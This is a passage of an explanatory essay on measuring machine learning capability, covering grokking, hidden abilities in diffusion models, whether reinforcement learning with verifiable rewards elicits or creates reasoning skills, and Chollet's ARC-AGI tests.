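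The same run shows why a training score can't define intelligence. The network got every training sum right both when it had only memorised the answers and later, when it could add. A network that stored the 3,830 answers and guessed the rest would also have a perfect training score, but would get about 1 per cent of the other sums right. The score on unseen sums does distinguish memorising from adding, but for 8,000 epochs it didn't show that the network was moving from one to the other.

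### How common is the delay?

Later research suggests that the delay depends heavily on the details of training. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, deliberately produced the delay on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of task where Power and colleagues had found it. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, one of the simplest methods in statistics, so it isn't limited to neural networks.

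*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) attributes the delay between memorising and generalising to the fact that memorising needs larger weights than the general solution does. All 20 of its runs on modular multiplication showed a delay, about 3.5 times as long as for addition. On the odd-number-of-ones task that Kim and Suzuki studied, accuracy on training and unseen examples rose together. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that a network with only 12,000 weights memorised slightly before it generalised. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) set out to avoid the delay by building networks with less freedom to memorise. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) reports that the choice of network design and training method can shorten the delay.

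These results are strong evidence against the view that networks in general memorise first and understand later. They don't affect the argument about training scores, because a single network that had memorised its examples before it could add is enough to support it.

The trigonometric method has also turned up in a diffusion model, a very different kind of network that makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained one to do modular addition with pictures instead of symbols, and found both the delay and the same trigonometric identities.

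### Small blue circles

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, also used diffusion models, but tested whether they could combine familiar ideas in a new way. They trained a model on tiny pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, 2,048 of each kind, but no small blue circles. They prompted the model with a few numbers giving the colour and size, and used a separate network, trained to recognise colours and sizes, to check whether the circle in each picture it produced was small and blue.

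At first, a prompt for a small blue circle produced something close to one of the three familiar kinds. Then the pictures suddenly began to move towards the right combination, though they were still wrong. Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already vary colour and size separately by then, but that the ordinary prompt did not make it do so. To test this, they saved copies of the model during training and tried two other ways of getting a small blue circle from each copy.

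| Method | What the researchers did | When it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Asked for a small circle in the usual blue | From about 8,000 steps, in some of five runs |
| Exaggerated prompt | Asked for a deeper blue than usual | From about 6,000 steps, in all five runs |
| Internal intervention | Strengthened the signal for "blue" and weakened the one for "large" inside the model | From about 6,000 steps, in all five runs |

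So for at least 2,000 steps, the model could produce small blue circles, but not from an ordinary prompt. In some runs, ordinary prompts still failed when training ended at 20,000 steps. The trained model's ceiling had risen before its trained ability. Results from the exaggerated prompt clearly count toward that ceiling, because the prompt only gives the same weights a better instruction. Counting the internal intervention stretches the definition, since no user could type it, but it also leaves the weights unchanged.

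The gap was larger with photographs of faces. Park and colleagues trained a model without any pictures of women wearing hats. With an internal intervention, the model began to produce such pictures after about 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still tended to produce women without hats after two million.

Park and colleagues distinguish their result from delayed generalisation. The network that learned to add was tested on more sums from the same table, while their network had to produce a combination that was missing from its training data. The adding network also developed its method gradually, whereas the ability to combine colour and size appeared suddenly, even when Park and colleagues used interventions to look for it. In both cases, a normal test would have shown the improvement only after it had happened.

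### Does the intervention supply the ability?

One objection is that if a model draws a small blue circle only after a researcher has adjusted its internals, the researcher may have supplied what the model lacked. Vygotsky's leading questions have the same weakness, since a strong enough hint gives away the answer.

Park and colleagues gave the model some help. They tried five shades of blue, including the usual one, and reported the best result. For the internal intervention, they tried four strengths for "blue" and four for "large", making 16 combinations. Choosing the best of several attempts raises a score, as in pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. But choosing one of 16 settings conveys at most four bits of information, and each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so nearly all of the drawing must have come from the model.

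The timing is even better evidence. The researchers had the same choice of settings at every stage of training, and none of them worked before about step 6,000. If the intervention itself contained the ability to draw small blue circles, it should have worked on earlier copies of the model too. Once the intervention worked, the model still lacked a reliable link between the ordinary prompt and that ability. I would count that link as part of being able to do the task on request, so I agree with the objection that training had more to do, but it doesn't show that the ability was absent.

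In another test, they took the part of the finished model that reads the prompt and put it into copies saved earlier in training. In some runs these copies could then draw small blue circles, starting with those saved at about the time the other interventions began to work, but in other runs they couldn't. This suggests that drawing and reading the prompt can develop separately, but the test is easier to object to than the others because the transplanted part had been trained for longer than the copies.

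A preprint on modular addition strengthens this objection. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained simple networks on 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 97. When the networks first got 99 per cent of the training sums right, they got essentially none of the unseen sums right, but the weights of each unit already rose and fell roughly like a wave. Swaroop measured each wave's frequency and phase (where its peaks fall) and built a new network from perfectly regular waves with the same frequencies and phases. This network got 85 per cent of the unseen sums right. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1 per cent, which is chance.

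Swaroop concludes that later training only sharpens a method that is already there. But Swaroop supplied the regular waves, knowing what a good solution looks like. When the rebuilt networks kept more of the original ones' features, such as the heights of the waves, they got only 37 to 63 per cent right, depending on how many wrong answers Swaroop had put in the training data. Swaroop also built networks with no training at all, choosing their phases at random except that each unit's output phase had to equal the sum of its two input phases. With 256 units, these got about 98 per cent right, so the trained networks may have contributed little beyond that rule. The rule is central to the method, and random weights don't follow it, so the trained networks had learned something general, though they were still some way from being able to add.

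In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left the middle layers of a transformer at their random starting values and trained only the tables that turn symbols into numbers at the input and numbers back into symbols at the output. The network then got every unseen sum right in addition modulo 199. Zhong and Andreas infer that some abilities are present in transformers before training. But the two tables contain about 400,000 adjustable numbers, roughly ten times as many as there are sums, and training set them using correct answers. Allowing that much help credits the untrained network with what training supplied. By that standard, the network could add before it had been given a single sum, and having an ability no longer distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one.

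Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this worry. Researchers often test whether a network follows a certain algorithm by matching its internal states to the algorithm's steps, changing those states, and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues showed that if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They got a perfect match even for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

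An intervention is therefore good evidence of a hidden ability only if it is simple and fails on networks that lack the ability. The adjustments to "blue" and "large" meet both conditions. Restricted loss is weaker evidence, because it keeps only the parts of the output that depend on the sum of the two numbers, at frequencies taken from the finished network. This objection mostly doesn't apply to excluded loss, since removing something from a network's output can't give it an ability. Excluded loss is therefore better evidence that the adding network changed its method before its test score rose.

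A failed intervention shows much less than a successful one. Swaroop tried the same rebuilding procedure on networks with a different type of unit. These networks got 99.6 per cent of unseen sums right on their own, but the rebuilt versions got less than 1 per cent, apparently because the networks used a slightly different method. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) similarly points out that a prompt that works shows that a model has an ability, but one that fails doesn't show that the model lacks it.

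## A language model before and after further training

Park and colleagues' network could draw small blue circles for some time before an ordinary prompt made it draw one. Large language models may also have abilities that ordinary prompts don't elicit. Developers first train a base model to predict a vast amount of text. Further training can then more than double its score on a mathematics test. The model may have learned mathematics it couldn't do before, or only become reliable at mathematics it could already do.

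Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model already has but doesn't reliably show. Capability creation is training that makes a model able to do what it could not practically do before. Elicitation raises trained ability towards the trained model's ceiling and capability creation raises that ceiling, but neither changes the learner's ceiling.

Further training usually takes one of two forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR can reward only answers that the model has produced, so many researchers suspect that it only elicits abilities the model already has.

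### Giving the model 256 attempts

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can fail a problem once and solve it the next time. Researchers therefore use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

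and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems.

Suppose a test has ten problems. On each attempt, the base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving any one of eight problems and no chance of solving the other two. After training, the model has a 90 per cent chance on each of six problems and no chance on the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
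| 1 | 1.6% | 54% |
| 16 | 22.1% | 60% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 60% |
| 256 | 79.5% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at the 69th attempt. Training made the model more than thirty times as good at one attempt, but left it unable to solve two problems it could solve before. Its trained ability rose and its ceiling fell, as in the second training step of the one-weight network.

In practice nobody knows p. Researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible sets of k attempts would include a correct one:

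pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50 per cent.

A high pass@256 is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. A programmer with good automatic tests can do that, but a student who wants one answer usually can't. Pass@256 therefore measures the best a model could do with 256 attempts and a perfect checker.

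### The curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RLVR across several training algorithms, model families and kinds of task. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts, but the base models often overtook them when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly helps a model find solutions it could already reach in fewer attempts.

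Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls the crossing "pass@k inversion" and gives detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. Zhou trained the model three times on olympiad-style problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on an easier set, MATH500. The scores after training are averages of the three runs.

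| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | Base | 10.2% | 39.2% | 69.1% |
| Omni-MATH | Trained | 25.1% | 49.6% | 68.3% |
| MATH500 | Base | 34.5% | 82.0% | 96.2% |
| MATH500 | Trained | 74.1% | 95.1% | 97.2% |

On Omni-MATH, the trained model leads by 15 points at one attempt but trails by less than a point at 256. On MATH500, the curves don't cross at all. These figures are good evidence that training added very little at 256 attempts, but much weaker evidence that it took anything away.

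### When every attempt fails

Zhou used a common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The method then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

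Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.38.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the average, which makes the top of the fraction 0 for every answer. (A tiny constant added to the bottom prevents division by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such a problem contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. The rewards give no basis for favoring one wrong answer over another. Eight correct answers give no signal either, though that matters less.

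On hard problems, the model usually fails all eight attempts. If its chance of success is 10 per cent per attempt, it fails all eight 43 per cent of the time. At a 1 per cent chance, that rises to 92 per cent of the time, and at 0.2 per cent, to 98 per cent.

### How training could lose a rare solution

A lack of signal explains why a model doesn't improve on a problem, but not why it would get worse. Unlike MENACE's beads, a network's weights affect its answers to every problem, so updates from easier problems also change its answers to hard ones. Zhou argues that these updates narrow the range of answers the model gives. The model can stop producing a rare correct solution before it has produced it often enough for training to reinforce it.

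If that is right, the losses should be concentrated among problems that the base model can solve but seldom does. Zhou called a problem "boundary" if the base model solved it in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts but had more than a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training lowered pass@256 on these problems by 39 points.

Zhou then changed the training to protect rare solutions. The base model first makes eight attempts at each problem. If at least one is correct, training goes ahead as usual. If none is, training uses no rewards for that problem and instead penalises the model for drifting from the base model's answers. On Omni-MATH this raised the score from 25.1 to 29.0 per cent with one attempt, and from 68.3 to 73.0 per cent with 256 attempts. Greater accuracy therefore does not necessarily require losing rare solutions.

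The size of the loss is harder to trust. Zhou counts an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model solved and the trained model didn't, but only 201 such losses across all types of problem. The total should include the boundary problems, so at least one of these counts must be wrong or refer to a different set of problems. The mechanism is plausible and the comparison between training methods supports it, but the drop of 39 points needs an independent check.

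### Right answers by luck

Pass@k usually checks only the final answer, a weakness that favours the base model. Many of these studies use the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Guessing at random 256 times gives a 23 per cent chance of hitting the right answer, and first narrowing the answer down to a hundred candidates, without solving the problem, raises that chance to 92 per cent.

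The curves could cross by luck even if training has removed no ability. A trained model that gives nearly the same answer every time has few chances to be right by accident, which would lower its score at 256 attempts relative to that of a base model that guesses widely. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) take a more favourable view of RLVR, based on measures that examine the reasoning as well as the answer.

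This is a serious objection to saying that a model "can do" every problem it solves once in 256 attempts. It applies equally when a new training method raises pass@256. Checking the reasoning would help in both cases, but a person or another model would then have to judge whether each solution is sound.

### Did the training stop too early?

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reply in *ProRL* that earlier studies ended training before new abilities had time to develop. They trained a model for longer and reported that it reached parts of the solution space it had not explored before. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile this result with the crossing curves. They think training first narrows what a model can do, then widens it if training continues.

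Their argument concerns the score that a network gives each possible next step before it converts the scores into probabilities. If rewards are measured against the average, the expected push on a step's score is proportional to

probability of the step × (its average reward − the average reward overall).

Suppose that at some point in a solution the model can take one of three steps. A familiar step leads to the right answer half the time, a poor step never does, and an excellent step always does. The table compares an early stage of training with a possible later one.

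| Step | Chance of success | Early probability | Early push | Later probability | Later push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 50% | +0.120 | 98.5% | −0.002 |
| Poor | 0% | 49% | −0.127 | 0.5% | −0.003 |
| Excellent | 100% | 1% | +0.007 | 1% | +0.005 |

Early on, the familiar step gets a push sixteen times as large as the excellent one because the model takes it much more often. The familiar step displaces the poor step until the average reward is slightly more than a half. At that point the familiar step is worse than average, and only the excellent step gains. This stage takes a long time because the pushes are small.

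The example assumes that the excellent step is still at 1 per cent when the later stage begins. If it has become much rarer by then, the model may never take it, in which case training can't reinforce it. Zhou describes this loss. In a single run, Zhou also compared the model after 300 and 1,000 updates. It scored 25.0 per cent at one attempt both times, but pass@256 fell from 70.2 to 68.4 per cent. That fits the first stage of Yao and colleagues' account and shows no sign of the second.

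Under the two-stage account, pass@256 should start to recover when familiar steps are close to certain. Researchers could test this by measuring the probabilities of those steps during training. This makes the account more testable than the explanation that pass@256 shrank only because training was too short. Yao and colleagues also suggest avoiding the narrowing by learning only from below-average answers, which makes failures less likely without directly strengthening the model's most likely solution. They report that this method gave competitive performance gains and kept most of the base model's variety.

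### Better at each step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by improving old ones. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70 per cent, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or 16.8 per cent. The model could already do each step some of the time, but it now needs about six attempts on average to solve the whole problem, down from about 400.

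To test this, they invented four systems of rules that a model was unlikely to have met in its earlier training. One resembles a simplified cipher machine. Each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25, and combining two settings adds the letters in each position, starting again at A after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained the models on 12,800 problems that each had one such operation, then tested them on problems with two to five.

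Wang and colleagues looked at the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. After training, 22.6 per cent of them were solvable, which they defined as a success rate of at least one in eight. The average success rate on these solvable problems was about 60 per cent. Lucky answers are therefore a less likely explanation, because a model that guesses wouldn't be right in most of its attempts. Success on whole problems also closely followed the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

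Whether training created this ability depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. In the five-step example, with a success rate of 0.24 per cent, 128 attempts have only a 27 per cent chance of producing a correct answer, so most such problems would look impossible. With 1,000 attempts the chance is 91 per cent. A user who could check each step and repeat it until it was right would need only about 17 single-step attempts to get through all five. The base model's maximum ability was already high with that kind of help, but the problem was practically out of reach without it, so it is fair to say that training created the ability to solve it unaided.

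Despite these gains, the Llama and Gemma models lost some of the single-step skills they had previously mastered, while the Qwen models lost much less. Training maximised the average reward, which can rise when a large gain on weak skills outweighs a loss on strong ones.

### Teaching at the edge of ability

Wang and colleagues could train on single steps because they had designed the problems. Nobody has a complete list of the steps for ordinary mathematics, and a problem that the model always fails provides no training signal for GRPO. Cai and colleagues get around this with a three-stage curriculum.

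They first measure what the model can do by having it make 256 attempts at each training problem, three times over, and recording how many attempts it needs for its first correct answer. Problems that take one attempt are "easy", and those that take 33 to 256 are "frontier" problems, with two classes in between. Problems that the model never solves are "beyond". The model may still be able to solve these, since its success rate on a problem it fails 256 times could be as high as about 1.2 per cent.

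Next, a stronger model, the teacher, writes worked solutions to a few of the frontier and beyond problems, and the student learns from them by supervised fine-tuning. The teacher has to justify each step, check its work about halfway through and consider another approach. Each round uses 20 to 43 of these solutions. They are meant to raise the student's chance of solving hard problems from almost nothing to a level high enough for reinforcement learning to detect. A group of eight attempts has a 7.7 per cent chance of including both right and wrong answers if the student's success rate is 1 per cent, and a 57 per cent chance if it is 10 per cent.

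Finally, the student trains with GRPO on the hardest range that still includes enough problems it can sometimes solve. The cycle then repeats with new measurements. Cai and colleagues ran three rounds on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using about 1,950 training problems. They tested the models on MATH500 and on the AIME exams from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Change in pass@256, standard training | Change in pass@256, curriculum |
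|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1 | +8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5 | +11 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14 | +17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −15 | +7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2 | +6 |
| Average | −0.5 | +9.8 |

The figures are percentage points, averaged over the three tests. The curriculum raised pass@256 for all five models. Standard training made almost no difference on average, but one model gained 14 points and another lost 15. So "RLVR doesn't expand what a model can reach" is a poor summary even of the standard method. Some of these changes may be noise, because each year's two AIME papers have only 30 problems in total, so one extra solution adds 3.3 points to that year's score.

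Cai and colleagues also counted the problems left unsolved after 256 attempts. The five starting models together left 538, and the curriculum made 226 of these solvable. Since 350 were unsolved afterwards, the models must have lost the ability to solve about 38 others. These counts are approximate. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper lists 86 problems as unsolved at the start, but the model's reported pass rates correspond to 53.

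The low starting scores are a bigger concern. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 86 per cent on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem. In this study it scored 0 per cent with one attempt and 16.7 per cent with 256. A limit on answer length could cause a gap like this by cutting off the model's reasoning, and test software can also change scores a good deal, as the ARC-AGI results will show. Whatever the cause, the model could already solve many problems that the study treats as beyond it, so training that only adapted it to the test conditions would look like an expansion of its abilities. At least three of the five models had also received further training before the study began, so they weren't base models in the usual sense.

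### What did the teacher contribute?

The students had access to a stronger model's solutions, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't provide. If those solutions account for most of the gain, the study shows that a model can learn from a better one, which nobody disputed. Cai and colleagues didn't train a copy on the worked solutions alone or run the curriculum without a teacher, so their results can't separate the effect of the solutions from that of the curriculum.

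The first round of training for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct offers some evidence that the student did more than copy the teacher's answers. The round began with 25 worked solutions, 15 of them to beyond problems, and then used only beyond problems for reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the number of beyond problems in the training set had fallen from 113 to 41, so at least 57 problems became solvable without the teacher having shown how to solve them.

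But the worked solutions may have taught the model a way of working. In the same round, the number of easy problems rose from 141 to 1,070, although the reinforcement learning included no problems that the model could already solve. Cai and colleagues argue that beyond problems give almost no signal unless something first makes them solvable, which was the purpose of the worked solutions. The teacher was therefore probably essential to this round, even if reinforcement learning produced much of the remaining improvement. The increase in easy problems also looks more like elicitation than creation, because the model had already solved nearly all of them within 32 attempts.

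A fair test would compare four copies of the same model: one trained with the full method, one with only the worked solutions, one with only the curriculum, and one with standard training for just as long. If the copy trained with only the worked solutions gained eight or nine points at 256 attempts, reinforcement learning would account for little of the full method's gain.

### A criterion based on what the model can reach

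In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) think that researchers argue too much about whether a method is supervised or uses rewards. They propose asking whether a method changes a model's accessible support, the set of behaviours that the model can practically produce within a given budget. The budget includes limits on the number of attempts, the amount of search and how far training may move the model from its starting point. They call it elicitation when training makes behaviours within this set more likely, and creation when training changes the set.

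They base the distinction on a formula for reinforcement learning that rewards good answers but penalises distance from the base model. The ideal result of this training is

new probability of an answer = (old probability × e^(R/β)) / Z.

R is the answer's reward, β sets how strongly the model must stay close to the base model, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 2 per cent and a reward of 1, while the wrong answers have a total probability of 98 per cent and a reward of 0 each. With β = 0.2, the right answer's 0.02 is multiplied by e⁵, or about 148, which gives 2.97. Z is 2.97 + 0.98 = 3.95, so the right answer's new probability is about 75 per cent. With β = 0.1, it is 99.8 per cent.

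The score at one attempt has risen from 2 per cent to 75, but training has only raised the probability of an answer the model already gave. If the old probability is exactly 0, the new one is 0 whatever the reward. But a language model gives almost every string of text some probability, however tiny. An answer with an old probability of one in a billion would reach only about one in seven million with β = 0.2, but 99 per cent with β = 0.04. The formula alone therefore can't separate elicitation from creation, so Li and Liu add a practical budget.

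The formula also describes ideal training, in which every possible answer counts in proportion to its probability. In ideal training, a correct answer always becomes more likely, so pass@k never falls. Zhou points out that the crossing must therefore come from the limits of real training, which uses only a few answers to each problem.

Li and Liu compare a model's behaviours to a landscape. Some lie in basins, where ordinary sampling finds them easily. Others lie in the tails and appear only after many attempts, and strengthening these still counts as elicitation. Behaviours behind barriers need a long series of unlikely steps, so reaching them requires changing how the model generates its answers, such as by adding search, tools, or rewards for intermediate steps. The last group has no support, and producing these behaviours requires new information or a different model.

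In the ten-problem example, raising the success rate on six problems from 2 to 90 per cent is elicitation if the budget is 256 attempts. Cai and colleagues' curriculum would count as creation wherever it made the model able to solve a problem that really was beyond it, even if the teacher's solutions were part of the cause. The gains on Wang and colleagues' five-step problems are creation with a budget of 128 attempts and mostly elicitation with 1,000. Li and Liu accept that the answer depends on the budget, and they offer no single way to measure accessible support. That limits the criterion, but anyone who uses it to claim that training created an ability still has to say what the model had failed to do, and after how much effort.

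### A criterion based on how much training has to add

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information training adds to a model's weights. A few examples should be enough to bring out an ability the model already has, while teaching it a new one should take many more.

Their measure uses the fact that predictions can compress data. If a model gives the correct label a probability of p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to transmit it. A label that the model expects with a probability of a half costs one bit, and one that it gives a probability of an eighth costs three. Donoway and colleagues add up the cost of every training label, measuring each one just before the model learns from it. They then subtract what the same number of new labels would cost the finished model:

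excess description length = total cost of the training labels − n × average cost of a test label after training.

Here n is the number of training examples. Suppose two models train on the same six examples. Before training, both give the correct label a probability of an eighth. After training, both have a test loss of 0.2 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 87 per cent.

| Example | Cost for model A (bits) | Cost for model B (bits) |
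|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 4.8 | 12.2 |
| Minus 6 × 0.2 | 3.6 | 11.0 |

Tests before and after training would show no difference between the models. But model A needed only 3.6 bits while model B needed 11, as if training only had to identify which of model A's existing skills to use. If the labels were random, each label would take 3 bits both during training and in the test, so the excess would be 0 however long the training lasted.

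Donoway and colleagues treat a small total excess, relative to the improvement, as a sign of elicitation. They also look at how the excess per example changes as the training set grows. A fall suggests elicitation, and an initial rise suggests teaching, their word for creation. After two examples, model A would already have had a test loss of 0.2 bits, and its excess would have been 1.8 bits per example, compared with 0.6 after six. Model B would have learned nothing useful from two examples, so its excess would have been 0, compared with 1.8 bits per example after six.

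A companion study reports supporting results. Teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in advance made learning a related task look like elicitation, and cut the information needed for that task by a factor of 10 to 100. This is a useful check because the researchers knew which models had the skill.

The measure also counts the bits needed to learn the required format, which a model may not know even if it knows the answers, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The result also depends on the training method, since some methods extract more from the same examples than others. A fair comparison between models therefore has to use the same method for both. The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't yet settle the dispute about reinforcement learning. It could, however, be applied to the worked solutions in Cai and colleagues' study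 to estimate how much the students learned from the teacher before they received any rewards.

The two criteria can classify the same case differently. Suppose a model never solves a type of problem in 1,000 attempts, but solves it reliably after training on three short examples. By Li and Liu's criterion, with a budget of 1,000 attempts, training has created an ability. By Donoway and colleagues' criterion, training has probably elicited one, because three short examples can't convey much information. The first criterion concerns what the model could do before training, while the second concerns how much training had to add. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release might need both, since testers could easily miss an ability that never appears in 1,000 attempts, even though it is easy to produce with three examples.

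## The ARC-AGI tests and the speed of learning

Model A needed two training examples to reach a level of skill that model B reached only after five. A may be better at learning, or it may have had less to learn because it already had most of the skill. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence is meant to distinguish these cases by weighing the new skills a system gains against the knowledge and experience it used to gain them.

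### The formula

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a system's intelligence is an average over all the tasks we care about:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| ω | How much we value that skill |
| Σ p | A sum over every course of practice that gets the learner to that level, each weighted by its probability p |
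| P | Priors: the share of the solution that the learner already contains at the start |
| E | Experience: the relevant new information that the learner receives while practising, relative to the length of the solution |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty: the share of the solution that neither the learner's starting state nor the simplest rule that fits the practice examples provides |

"The solution" here means the shortest program that performs the task well enough. A learner that often fails to reach the required level loses credit, because the sum leaves out the courses of practice in which it fails.

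Generalisation difficulty, the least familiar of these quantities, is high when the shortest rule that fits the examples already seen is a poor guide to the test. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

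Suppose the shortest solution to some task is 100 bits long, and that ω, θ and the sum of the probabilities are all 1. A fast learner starts with 10 of the bits, gets another 40 from ten examples and works out the remaining 50 itself. A slow learner starts with the same 10 bits but has to go through the examples ten times. Chollet counts information again if the learner failed to absorb it the first time, which brings the slow learner's experience to 90 bits. Repeating the examples wouldn't count against the fast learner, because they would contain nothing new to it. A third learner's developers built in 90 of the 100 bits, and it gets 5 more from the examples.

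| Learner | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Slow | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Well prepared | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three end up with the same skill. The well-prepared learner needs the least practice but gets the lowest score, because its knowledge raises P and leaves it less to work out. If a network has already mastered a task and takes it again, it starts with the whole solution, so GD is 0 and so is its score. By this formula, training a network on a task can't make it more intelligent at that task, only at others.

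Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's. Chollet offers it as a guide to designing tests and doesn't claim that it is the one true definition.

### How data can buy skill

Chollet counts experience against a system because enough of it can produce skill without improving the system's ability to generalise. For example, a program might store every situation it has met, along with the right action, and treat each new situation like the most similar one in its store. Copying the nearest case would never make it better at generalising. But if its owner could generate unlimited data, the store would become so dense that every new situation would be nearly identical to an old one, and the program could play any video game well.

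His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

If a person plays chess well, we can safely infer that she is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and she must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't infer this about a machine that reached the same level in a different way, much as n-back scores stopped indicating reasoning ability after practice on the task. Chollet therefore says that two systems should be compared on the same tasks, starting with similar knowledge and reaching the same level of skill. The more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience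 to reach that level. He calls a learner's ceiling its "potential" and says that comparing potentials is not comparing intelligence.

### What an ARC task asks

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to put these conditions into practice. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured input and output grids. In one task, every input grid has a red shape and a blue shape some way apart, and the output grid shows the red shape moved until it touches the blue one. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has to draw the output grid, and the answer is correct only if the grid's size and the colour of every cell are right.

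The tasks assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which infants seem to have from a very early age. It includes simple geometry, small numbers, and the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals. The tasks leave out letters and arrows because people have to learn what they mean. Every task has its own rule, and a private set of tasks keeps developers from preparing for the exact questions.

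The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as the first version but uses rules that combine several steps. According to the foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people spend about 30 seconds on a task from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second. The best AI score on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 was 3.0 per cent. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4 at 8.6 per cent. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent, and in September OpenAI reported its own figure of 95.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

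### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of grids with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The earlier versions gave the player examples, but here it has to gather evidence by acting, and has to guess the goal as well as the rules. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

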